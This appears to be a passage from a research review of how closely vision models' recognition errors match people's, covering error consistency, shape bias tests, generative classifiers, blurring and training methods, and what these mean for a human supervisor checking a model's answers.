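Mixing easy and hard images can also hide differences between kinds of model. Xu and colleagues therefore returned to the 2021 images and used a clustering method to divide 65 combinations of distortion type and strength into four groups, based on how much each combination lowered people's accuracy. People recognised images in the easiest group about as well as undistorted ones, and were guessing in the hardest group. Xu and colleagues compared models with people on the two middle groups, called here mildly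 and severely distorted.

They gave each model a score that averaged its error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, divided by the same average for pairs of people. A model that agreed with people as well as they agreed with one another would score 1. The kinds of model ranked differently in the two groups:

| | Mild distortion | Severe distortion |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-type models and BLIP | Higher | Higher |
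| Convolutional networks | Higher | Lower |
| Vision transformers | Lower | Higher |

Only the image-and-text models did relatively well in both groups, and BLIP's score was especially stable. Xu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that learning from language may make a model's confusions more like people's, and that BLIP may have benefited from training partly on machine-written captions. The versions of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder scored better on mild distortion than on severe distortion, much like ordinary convolutional networks, so training with language did not override the effect of the encoder.

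People misclassified the same images as one another far more consistently than any model did. Under mild distortion, though, several models agreed with people on the wrong labels almost as well as people agreed with one another. Xu and colleagues think that mild distortions often create "false leads", hiding the right answer while suggesting a particular wrong one. Under severe distortion, false leads became rarer and people's errors varied more from person to person.

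Vision transformers may score low on mildly distorted images partly because of their accuracy. They were often more accurate than the other models, and dividing a model's score by the score for pairs of people does not correct for the model being more accurate than people. The kinds of model also differ in both training data and design, and Xu and colleagues say they cannot tell how much training contributed. They also group EfficientNet with the transformers, although it is normally classed as a convolutional network.

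These results are a finer analysis of the same human errors as the 2021 findings. The errors came from four volunteers per condition, so anything unusual about those few people would affect both sets of results.

### Chat models

CLIP and BLIP are older and much smaller than the multimodal chat models people now use. *More Accurate, Less Human* has the broadest error-consistency results for chat models. It covers 45 models, of which 30 are chat models, and 23 of those come from companies that do not release the model itself. The models and ten volunteers classified the same 80 silhouettes. The chat models received each silhouette with a list of the 16 categories and answered in text.

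Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people. Four of them, all closed chat models, also reached the human-to-human ceiling, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 fell short, with a median of 78% of the ceiling. Accuracy was a poor guide to how human-like a model's errors were, with a correlation of only 0.38 between the two rankings. Among the seven openly released chat models, LLaVA-1.5-7B had the most human-like errors, although it was less accurate than people. It uses CLIP to process images, and CLIP nearly reached the ceiling on its own.

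This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, but they tested no chat models and used other kinds of image. Silhouettes are also one of the five image sets on which models' errors had already become more human-like by 2021. The four chat models' errors might be much less human-like on noisy or low-contrast pictures, where more accurate models had shown no such improvement.

Eighty images are also very few. If people get about three-quarters of them right, each person makes only about 20 errors. With 23 closed models in the comparison, a few could reach the ceiling by luck even if all of them were slightly below it, and the paper claims only that the best models match people. A model could also exceed the ceiling, because both people's lapses lower their agreement with each other, whereas a model set to give the same answer every time adds no lapses of its own. On the other hand, the four models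 were more accurate than people, which limits how high their kappa could go, so their scores are still impressive.

No comparable results for newer chat models appear to have been published. *AppCon-Bench* (2026) reports kappas between people and various vision-language models on judgements about how materials look. The larger models, with 27 to 38 billion parameters, generally agreed with people more. But these kappas seem to compare answers, so two observers who are both right count as agreeing. The larger models were also more accurate, which would raise this kind of agreement even if their errors were nothing like people's.

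In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) examined the kinds of error models make. They had nine models from 2017 to 2025 describe each of 200 scenes in a sentence. Half the scenes were everyday photographs and half were film frames showing complicated social situations. Twenty people also described each scene, and 50 others voted for the best description, which became the standard for judging the rest.

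The four older models' descriptions of the film frames were worse than the lowest-ranked human descriptions. Those from the five chat models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, were nearly as good as the highest-ranked human descriptions. The chat models rarely missed an important object, misnamed one, invented one, or recognised one but left it out. The film frames may have been in their training data, but the chat models did about as well on 100 new pictures that had never been online.

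One remaining difference was that a chat model sometimes relied most on a different part of an image than people did. Murlidaran and Eckstein found this by covering a third of each image at a time and measuring how much the descriptions changed. This difference did less harm to the descriptions than the other kinds of error, but it suggests that a model can give a human-sounding answer for different reasons than a person would. If smoke hid the part of a scene that the model relied on, a person looking at another part might not expect the model to fail.

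That finding is tentative, since there were only three masked versions of each image to compare. The drop in each kind of error is also approximate, because the researchers had to inspect the older models' object detectors but ask the chat models follow-up questions to find errors. They counted errors by kind, so their results don't show whether people and chat models make mistakes on the same scenes.

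### How long people look

Most of the human data in these comparisons come from people who saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. With more time to look, they might have made errors less like a model's.

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, varied how long people could look at pictures of 51 objects. The pictures were made from 3D models, with some objects upright and some turned to odd angles. Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve saw it for 150 milliseconds. A mask followed each picture, and people chose between two labels, so guessing would give 50%. Everyone then saw the same pictures again without a time limit and took about two seconds on average.

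| | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

When people saw the images for only 40 milliseconds, they found the unusual poses about as hard as the five vision networks did. With no time limit, people made almost no errors, but the networks had no way to use extra time. The best of the five networks scored only 70.1%, despite being trained on 3.6 billion images. Chat models varied widely, from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which nearly matched people with no time limit, to Claude 3 Opus, which scored 45.8%.

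Ollikka and colleagues chose 45 of the 96 unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, had failed on them, which could have biased the test against networks. But on the 51 poses that EfficientNet got right, people with no time limit were nearly perfect, while the best of the five networks reached 82%. Seeing the pictures a second time may have helped people a little, though the researchers expected a negligible effect.

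In the 40-millisecond results, people and networks were almost equally accurate (69.8% and 67.1%). Kappa could have reached about 0.94 at those accuracies, so unequal accuracy cannot explain a low score. The networks' errors were much more consistent with one another than with people's. For example, all the networks took a stretcher with thin legs for a matchstick, while most people recognised it from its overall structure. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline resembles a lampshade, but the networks recognised it, perhaps from the pattern on its body.

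The comparison has weaknesses. Choosing images that fooled EfficientNet probably made the other networks look more alike, though the difference in their accuracy between the two groups of poses would by itself produce a kappa of only about 0.08. Human errors are also less consistent because people guess a lot when they see a picture for 40 milliseconds, and because the researchers had to combine three people's answers to cover every image. Ollikka and colleagues did not calculate error consistency for the chat models.

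Even without kappa, the results on unusual poses are fairly clear for people who have time to look. They get about 99% of the images right, so nearly all of the networks' errors would be on images that people recognise. A person with enough time could therefore correct the machine, but could predict almost none of its errors from their own difficulty with the images.

But more time doesn't remove every human error. Li and colleagues gave people 2.5 seconds per picture, more than twelve times as long as in the 2021 experiments, and they still averaged only 47%. A longer look can help someone make sense of an odd angle, but it can't reveal what stickers have covered. Error consistency measured at 200 milliseconds may therefore be a reasonable guide to the errors a machine would share with a supervisor when an object is mostly hidden, but a poor one when the object is just seen from an odd angle.

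## Do the models recognise objects by shape, as people do?

Large pretrained models rely on shape more than older networks did, but estimates of the difference depend heavily on the test. In the best-known test, people go by an object's shape about 96% of the time when its surface texture suggests something else, while the first networks tested did so 17% to 43% of the time. Some recent models come close to the human figure. Researchers now dispute what this test measures, and there is little evidence that relying on shape makes a model's errors more like people's.

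### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, to find out whether an observer identifies objects by shape or texture (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*).

They made the pictures by neural style transfer, which uses a trained network to combine two pictures. The network's activity in response to the first picture captures its layout. For the second picture, statistics of the network's activity, pooled over the whole picture, describe its patterns but not where they are. An algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new picture until it matches the layout of the first and the patterns of the second.

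The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and the textures from 48 other pictures. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur, and those for manufactured objects showed many copies side by side, such as rows of bottles. All four networks in the study had classified every source picture correctly. The researchers made 1,280 cue-conflict images from the 7,680 possible pairings of shape and texture, and showed them to ten volunteers. The instructions did not mention shape or texture, and told the volunteers that there was no right or wrong answer.

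### What shape bias leaves out

*Shape bias* is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The calculation leaves out answers that match neither cue, such as calling the elephant-skinned cat a boat. The table shows how this affects four imaginary models that each label 100 images. The first two models come from an example in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

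| | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| Model B | 8 | 2 | 90 | 80% |
| Model C | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Model C after damage | 30 | 10 | 60 | 75% |

Models A and B have the same shape bias, although B hardly ever recognises the shape. After damage, model C recognises fewer shapes, but its shape bias rises because it has lost even more of its ability to recognise textures.

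Something like this happens in real networks. Kim and colleagues stored the numbers inside several ResNets at decreasing precision, from 32 bits down to 2. The networks became less accurate, but their shape bias on cue-conflict images rose. On a different set of images, which measured the use of each cue separately, the networks became worse at using shape and at using texture.

### The original result

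When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, the volunteers nearly always identified it by shape, while the networks more often went by texture. The volunteers had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The human shape bias of 95.9% also leaves out the images on which the volunteers chose neither the shape nor the texture. They chose the shape on about 78% of the images, according to the 2020 study by Geirhos and colleagues, which implies that they chose the texture on about 3% and neither on about 19%. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in the original paper that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

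The shape-bias score can be misleading when comparing models. AlexNet's score was nearly twice ResNet-50's, but the 2020 study found that the two gave the shape answer about equally often, on 19% and 18% of the images. The comparison is rough because the 2020 study may have used slightly different versions of the networks and combined their fine-grained labels differently. Still, AlexNet's higher score seems to come mostly from recognising fewer textures.

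Geirhos and colleagues thought the networks had learned to use texture because it helped them label ImageNet photographs. They tested this with Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph is repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserves the object's outline, but its texture no longer indicates the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same design trained on ordinary ImageNet.

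They also tested BagNets, networks that process only small patches of an image and cannot relate distant parts. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the stylised ones. Tiny patches are therefore enough to identify many ImageNet photographs, and training does little to make a network learn more than the task requires.

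### Shape bias in larger models

None of the 52 models that Geirhos and colleagues compared in 2021 had as strong a shape bias as people, but several kinds had a stronger one than standard convolutional networks. Vision transformers scored higher than most of those networks. Adversarial training also raised shape bias, and stronger adversarial training raised it more. The adversarially trained networks had learned only from ImageNet, so shape bias can increase without a larger training set.

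Later models came closer to people. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues reported a shape bias of 87% for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Imagen, an image generator, has scored 99% when used as a classifier, and models whose training imitated a child's developing eyesight have scored 90% to 94%, according to *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025).

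However, large models trained on captions do not always score high. Kim and colleagues tested three versions of OpenCLIP, a family of publicly available CLIP-type models trained on about two billion web images. On the original cue-conflict images, two of the three showed no clear preference for either cue.

The shape bias of multimodal chat models also depends on how the prompt is worded. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), Gavrikov and colleagues moved shape bias from 49% to 72% by changing only the wording. A published figure may therefore not apply once someone rewrites the instructions.

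### Is the texture cue only texture?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture in a cue-conflict image often includes colours and recognisable pieces of outline from its source. Parts of a chair can remain visible in a boat with a chair "texture", for example, so a network that answers "chair" might be responding to these small shapes.

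Kim and colleagues found some statistical support for this. They compared networks' performance on each category of cue-conflict image with their performance on silhouettes and line drawings, which contain almost no texture. The shape answers were related to performance on line drawings but not silhouettes, and the texture answers were also related to performance on the shape pictures. If the two cues were separate, only the shape answers should be related to performance on these pictures.

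The two cues may also be unequally strong. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture covers more of the image. In some images, one cue hides the other. For example, when a keyboard is given elephant texture, the keyboard is no longer visible. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such images. The participants' agreement with one another was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. People may therefore have chosen shape in the original experiment partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

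The icons that the volunteers clicked on showed each object's outline, which Burgert and colleagues suggest could have nudged unsure volunteers towards shape.

Another complaint is that the test ignores any label outside its own options. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", but "rabbit" isn't an option, the experimenter records "cat" even though the network did not recognise one. Kim and colleagues report that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet chose the shape on 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 21% when all their labels counted, compared with 20% and 30% when only the test's labels counted. These averages imply a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted ones. Restricting the labels does distort the score, but it seems to make networks look more shape-biased, so it cannot explain why they score so far below people.

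### Taking one cue away

Burgert and colleagues argue that a conflict between cues shows which cue stands out more, but not which one an observer needs. They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into 9 or 36 squares and shuffling them. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photograph to greyscale.

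Twenty people took part, choosing from written category names this time, with a button for pictures they couldn't make out. The table shows the percentage of their normal accuracy that people and networks kept:

| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
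| Vision transformer | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

Shuffling the 36 squares of an image lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy far more than smoothing the texture did. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape (the form of an object's parts) and that the texture bias was an artefact of the cue-conflict images. CLIP's results were the closest to people's in every column, but it was the only image-and-text model compared.

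However, the shuffling was stronger than the smoothing. By the researchers' measurements, smoothing left about half of an image's texture, whereas shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of its shape. We would expect shuffling to do more damage even to a network that used shape and texture equally. The researchers acknowledge that their methods only reduce each cue. They also chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 classified them with high confidence, so the results may not hold for harder pictures.

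The same table supports part of the original claim. People lost 2% of their accuracy when half the texture was smoothed away, while the basic ResNet-50 lost 20%, so this network depended on texture much more than people did. With modern training, the same network design lost 13%.

The features networks rely on also vary with the kind of picture. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on aerial and satellite photographs and found that they relied more on texture and less on local shape than networks trained on ordinary photographs. The categories included fields and residential areas, which have characteristic patterns but no fixed outline, so the result may not apply to vehicles seen from above. But it suggests that a network's shape bias on everyday objects is a poor guide to how it handles overhead images.

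### The arrangement of parts

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise how the parts of an object fit together, not just individual parts such as a wheel or an ear. It uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. Because both pictures contain the same pieces, a model that uses only local evidence cannot tell them apart.

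A model's *configural shape score* is the percentage of pairs in which it names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would give about 1%. Unlike shape bias, this score cannot rise just because a model gets worse at using texture.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 models. Two vision transformers had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%, but different configural scores. The first, trained on labelled photographs, scored 24%, and the second, an image-and-text model called SigLIP, scored 78%. The best models overall came close to people, and had learned either from images and text or from unlabelled images.

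Across all the models, the correlation between the configural score and shape bias was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The two measures diverged most clearly when researchers had deliberately raised shape bias. Training on stylised images, adversarial training and a method that silences all but the most active units each increased shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the configural score.

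Lu and colleagues found something similar with scenes whose contents form a larger, hidden shape that people notice easily. A ResNet-50 with a high shape bias from training on stylised images did only a little better than an ordinary ResNet-50, naming the hidden shape in 14% of these pictures compared with 9%.

Doshi and colleagues tested how the better models combined distant parts by limiting which image patches could share information in the middle layers of DINOv2. This vision transformer, trained without labels, had scored 61%. Its score dropped sharply when patches could use information only from their near neighbours, but barely changed when they could use only more distant patches. DINOv2 therefore seems to recognise these objects by relating widely separated parts. This is closer to what people mean by seeing a shape than a high shape bias is, although the evidence comes from painting-like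 pictures of only nine kinds of object.

### The case for the cue-conflict test

The original conclusion rests on silhouettes and line drawings as well as cue-conflict images. The same networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have no competing texture or background pattern. Geirhos and colleagues recognised that a network trained on photographs might fail on drawings simply because they look so unfamiliar, so they turned to style transfer, which keeps an image closer to a natural photograph.

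The extra texture in the background also cannot fully explain the networks' answers. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet was tested on the same images, and it gave the shape answer in 81% of the cases where its answer matched either the shape or the texture. The icons could have influenced only the volunteers. The networks had correctly classified all the source pictures, so failure to recognise the original objects does not explain their answers.

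Some of the disagreement is about words. Burgert and colleagues argue against an "inherent" texture bias, but Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the bias to the training data rather than the networks' design. Geirhos and colleagues also defined texture broadly enough to include many small copies of an object, which Burgert and colleagues might describe as local shape. Both groups agree that basic ImageNet networks rely heavily on local detail.

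The newer tests also have problems. Kim and colleagues replaced the cue-conflict images with 6,000 cleaner ones and scored shape and texture separately, by how high each model ranked the right label. On these images, a standard ResNet-50 showed almost no preference between shape and texture, with a texture score of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on cue-conflict images. But they took the shapes from ten categories, such as clocks and hourglasses, and the textures from ten others, such as strawberries and brain coral, so the result may partly reflect which categories they chose.

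Smoothing away texture tests how well a model recognises objects without it, whereas a cue-conflict image tests what the model does when the texture is misleading. Camouflage paint changes a vehicle's surface but leaves most of its outline, so cue-conflict tests may be more relevant to combat identification, although none of these studies included military vehicles.

### Does following shape lead to human-like errors?

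If networks make unusual errors because they follow texture, teaching them to follow shape should make their errors more like people's. Geirhos and colleagues looked for this in an appendix to their 2020 study. They compared networks with different amounts of stylised training on the cue-conflict images:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | 20.5% | 21.4% | 34.7% | 81.4% |
| Error consistency with people | 0.066 | 0.068 | 0.098 | 0.195 |

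Error consistency with people rose with shape bias, but even for the most shape-biased network it was well below the 0.331 found between people. The researchers concluded that networks that rely on shape make more human-like errors.

Part of this rise comes from the scoring. The analysis counts the shape category as correct, so a network that switches from texture to shape automatically becomes more accurate, which raises its highest possible kappa with people. That maximum was only 0.12 for the standard ResNet-50. If the most shape-biased network chose the shape or texture category on 80% of images, about as often as people did, it was right on about 65% of images and its maximum was about 0.70.

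The shape-biased network's error consistency was therefore less than a third of its maximum, compared with more than half for the standard network. The increase from 0.068 to 0.195 still means more agreement with people than chance predicts, but it is weak evidence that the same images had become hard for the network as for people, and for the same reasons, especially with only four networks to compare.

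Sketches are a fairer test, because they contain little texture and the correct answer doesn't depend on which cue the experimenter favours. In the 2021 comparison, the adversarially trained networks had a higher shape bias than nearly all the other models, but Geirhos and colleagues found that they made much the same errors on sketches as standard networks. If shape bias led to human-like errors, their errors should have differed from those of the standard networks.

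CLIP's errors on sketches were among the most human-like, and CLIP also came closest to people when Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time. Human-like errors and a human-like use of cues therefore sometimes occur together. But CLIP differs from the basic ResNet-50 in its design, the size of its training set and its use of captions, and any of these could have produced both similarities.

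## What makes a model's errors more like a person's?

Blurring pictures before a model classifies them has produced the highest error consistency with people reported on the standard benchmark, and it requires no retraining. Researchers have also made models more human-like in some ways by using image generators as classifiers, imitating a child's developing eyesight, training models on where people look, and training them on which objects people find similar. However, the studies of the last three methods did not measure error consistency.

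### Classifying with an image generator

Most models in this research are discriminative, meaning that they learn to tell categories apart. They can use any clue that separates the categories, including a typical background. A generative model has to learn what a whole object looks like to draw one. Since the nineteenth century, some scientists have suspected that human vision also works this way, by inferring what could have caused the image on the retina. If they are right, a generative model might make more human-like mistakes than a discriminative one.

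Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned three text-to-image generators into classifiers. Two of them, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to produce images by removing noise. A diffusion model classifies a picture in four steps:

1. Add random noise to the picture.
2. Have the model remove the noise once for each of the 16 categories, each time with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog".
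3. Measure how much each reconstruction differs from the original picture.
4. Repeat this with different amounts of noise, average the differences for each category, and choose the category with the smallest average.

A prompt that names the right object should help the model restore the picture. The average difference approximates how improbable the picture is under each prompt. If all the categories are equally likely beforehand, the best answer is the one that makes the picture most probable. The third generator, Parti, builds a picture piece by piece and gives this probability directly.

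The table shows how the generators compared with three discriminative models on the 2021 benchmark:

| | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| CLIP | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

The image generator Imagen had the highest error consistency of any model at the time, but being a generator does not guarantee human-like errors. Stable Diffusion and Parti scored lower than CLIP, despite a much higher shape bias. Among the image encoders that *More Accurate, Less Human* compares, BEiT and MAE had the lowest error consistency on silhouettes. Both had learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which is also a kind of generation.

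Jaini and colleagues acknowledged that their models differed in size, training data, image resolution and the component that processes text, so they could not attribute the results to any one difference. They suspected that training with diffusion noise makes a model ignore fine texture, so they tested this on an ordinary ResNet-50. Adding the noise during training raised its shape bias from 21% to 57% and its error consistency from 0.21 to 0.24. Adding it during testing as well raised shape bias to 78%, but accuracy fell to 43% and error consistency to 0.18.

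The method is also slow because the model has to reconstruct each picture for every category. Jaini and colleagues do not consider it a practical classifier.

### Imagen's small pictures

Imagen was as accurate as people on blurred pictures but much less accurate on pictures that contained only fine detail. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* suggests that Imagen made human-like errors because its test pictures had been shrunk. Jaini and colleagues reduced every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, the size their version of Imagen works on, whereas most other models receive 224 × 224 pixels. Shrinking a picture removes fine detail and keeps the coarse layout, which engineers call low-pass filtering.

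To test this explanation, the researchers removed detail from the test pictures they gave OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a discriminative model, without changing the model. They shrank the pictures to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged them again, blurred them, or applied a filter they had optimised for error consistency.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original pictures | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
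| OpenCLIP, shrunk pictures | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, optimised filter | 0.38 | 95% | 73% |
| People | 0.43 | 96% | 72% |

Blurring reduced the gap between the model and the human-to-human ceiling from 0.15 to 0.06, a 60% reduction. The optimised filter did only slightly better and also mostly removed fine detail. The filter's score may be a little too high, because the researchers fitted its 12,544 values to fewer than 12,000 pictures and then tested it on the same pictures.

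Blurring also raised the error consistency of almost every other model tested, including convolutional networks, though the gain was largest for OpenCLIP models. As the pictures became blurrier, error consistency peaked and then fell while shape bias kept rising, so a model can become more shape-biased while its errors become less like people's.

Some of the gain could come from accuracy, since blurring lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to the human average of 72%. If both accuracies were measured on a single set of pictures, that change would raise the highest possible kappa from 0.84 to 1, an increase of 19%, but the actual kappa rose by 32%. The CLIP model that Jaini and colleagues tested was 71% accurate, almost the same as people, but its error consistency was only 0.28. Matching people's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make a model's errors like theirs, although accuracy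 could still differ more on particular kinds of picture.

The experiment shows that a model can make human-like errors without being a generator. It doesn't show that generative training has no effect on Imagen, whose error consistency was lower than OpenCLIP's on equally small pictures. Shrinking the pictures also doesn't explain the shape bias of the other two generators, because Parti received pictures of 256 × 256 pixels and Stable Diffusion 512 × 512, and both still chose the shape more than 90% of the time.

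### What people can see in 200 milliseconds

Blurring may work because it gives the model roughly the detail that the volunteers could see. The eye's optics blur an image slightly, and the retina and early visual system lose more detail. Psychologists describe the overall effect with the *contrast sensitivity function*, which they find by measuring how much contrast people need to see stripes of different widths. People need far more contrast to see very fine stripes than wider ones, especially when the stripes appear only briefly.

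The volunteers in the 2021 experiments saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, while the models received every pixel. The researchers used measurements from 1979 to estimate people's contrast sensitivity for that exposure and the pictures' size on the screen. A blur about 2.5 pixels wide best matched this estimate and also gave the highest error consistency.

They then filtered the pictures with the contrast sensitivity function itself, which gave an error consistency of 0.365. This is better evidence than the match in blur width because the function came from separate experiments on striped patterns and had not been tuned to the volunteers' errors. The function is still an approximation, because the original measurements used moving or flickering stripes and the researchers had to adapt them for pictures that appear and disappear suddenly.

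### Shared strategy or shared loss of detail?

Blurring the input doesn't change how the model processes it, so the rise from 0.28 to 0.37 suggests that part of the difference between the model's errors and people's came from what each could see, rather than how each recognised objects. Similarly, two people with the same eyesight who read in the same way will make different errors on an eye chart if one of them takes off their glasses.

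Xu and colleagues make the common inference that when a model copes with a distortion better than people do, it must be using features that people don't use or give less weight to. That may be true, but people might use the same features if they had time to see them.

The shared loss of detail raised the model's shape bias from 60% to 96%, presumably because the blur removed much of the texture and left the shape. But the model hasn't learned to prefer shape, so its shape bias would return to 60% with sharp pictures.

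If a model and people share a strategy, they should make similar errors under other viewing conditions too. The obvious test is to give people more time, but the researchers decided against it because they expected people to make fewer errors, many of them random lapses. They also expected people to move their eyes around the picture, which would make the task less purely perceptual.

Earlier studies offer some indirect evidence on longer viewing. They found that networks' sensitivity to fine and coarse detail resembles that of people with unlimited time. If so, a network given sharp pictures and a person in no hurry have access to similar detail, and any large difference in their errors must have another cause. In the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, people with no time limit recognised objects in unusual poses much better than networks did, which suggests that people and networks use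 different strategies, at least for those poses.

The study does not report misclassification agreement, so it is unclear whether blurring makes the model choose the same wrong labels as people.

A model with blurred input might share the errors a supervisor would make at a glance, but a supervisor with time to zoom in would see details that the blur had removed. The blur would need to match the supervisor's viewing conditions, and no experiment has yet shown that a filter chosen for longer viewing would make the errors more alike.

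### The price in accuracy

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* also measures how far error consistency and accuracy conflict, by calculating the best combinations of the two that any model could achieve on the 2021 benchmark. The calculation starts from another way of writing kappa:

kappa = 2(r − pq) / (p + q − 2pq)

Here p is the model's accuracy, q is a volunteer's accuracy, and r is the share of images that both get right. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, p was 0.85, q was 0.75 and r was 0.68, which again gives a kappa of 0.26.

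Once the model's accuracy is fixed, only r can change. To agree with the volunteers as much as possible, the model should be right on roughly the pictures that most of them got right, and wrong on the rest. The researchers found the pattern of right and wrong answers that agrees most with the volunteers' at every level of accuracy, in each of the benchmark's 46 conditions. They then combined the conditions to find the highest overall error consistency for each overall accuracy.

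The maximum agreement with people is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%. Above that accuracy, even a perfectly designed model could become more accurate only by agreeing less with people.

The maximum is well above the human-to-human ceiling of 0.43, because a model can resemble the average person more closely than individuals resemble one another. Suppose three people each misclassify a different easy picture through a lapse of attention. Any two of them disagree on two pictures, but a model that makes none of these mistakes disagrees with each person on only one.

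Existing models are far from this limit. OpenCLIP with blurred pictures reaches 0.37 at an accuracy of 72%, so in principle a model could be both more accurate and more human-like. But the researchers calculated the limit from the volunteers' answers, and nobody knows how to build a model that reaches it. They also suspect that the conflict between being accurate and being human-like is not only mathematical, because a model that is more accurate than people probably uses features that people do not.

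A fielded system would make more mistakes if its pictures were blurred. On 1,000 pictures like those in the benchmark, OpenCLIP would make about 220 errors with the original pictures and 280 with blurred ones. A supervisor checking its answers would have to catch at least 60 more errors to make up for the blur. Blurring could add even more errors in combat identification if a small detail, such as a marking, distinguished a friendly vehicle from a hostile one.

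A developer might avoid this loss of accuracy by using sharp pictures for identification and a blurred copy of each only to estimate whether a person would find it hard at a glance. The system would then warn the supervisor about difficult pictures, but its errors would not become more human-like.

### Training on a child's view of the world

Blurring pictures at test time doesn't change the model, but training could change what it learns to use. Lu and colleagues designed a training method, the *developmental visual diet*, that imitates how eyesight matures from birth to age 25. Early in training, the pictures are blurred, almost colourless and missing their faintest patterns. Over 300 passes through the training set, they gradually become sharper and more colourful, and fainter patterns appear. The tests then use ordinary sharp pictures.

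The researchers trained several versions of a ResNet-50 on 1.5 million pictures. The version that favoured accuracy had a shape bias of 70%, compared with 34% after ordinary training, and was slightly more accurate (65% compared with 63%). The most shape-biased version reached 90%. After training on ImageNet, that version named the hidden shape in 36% of the scenes that contain one, compared with 21% for the best of the other models.

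The contrast limits contributed more to the network's shape bias than the blur did. Shape bias was 73% with only the contrast limits and 41% with only the blur. The contrast limits remove the weakest patterns in each picture, whether coarse or fine. Fine patterns tend to be the weakest in natural pictures, so the limits probably remove a good deal of fine detail too. Shape bias was also lower when the researchers shuffled the order of the stages of development.

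Lu and colleagues tested their network for shape bias, recognition of hidden shapes and resistance to damaged pictures, but not for error consistency. The network's accuracy fell at about the same rate as people's as pictures became blurrier, but this is only a very loose similarity.

The closest evidence on errors comes from Jang and Tong (2024), who trained networks on blurred pictures. Their networks had slightly higher error consistency with people than standard ones, but it stayed below 0.2. Blurring during training may help less than blurring during testing because the network learns to cope with blur and may then recognise blurred pictures that people cannot.

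### Training on where people look

An earlier approach trained networks to rely on the same parts of a picture as people. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used data from ClickMe, an online game in which players mark the parts of a picture they think matter for recognising the object. The marks from many players form an importance map. The researchers made a similar map for a network by calculating how strongly each pixel affects the network's answer.

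One study compared maps of the image regions that 84 networks relied on with maps of the regions people marked, and scored each network as a percentage of the agreement between people. DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38%. Networks more accurate than DenseNet121 tended to score lower, and the most accurate scored 22%. People usually marked parts of the object, such as an animal's face, while networks relied more on the surroundings.

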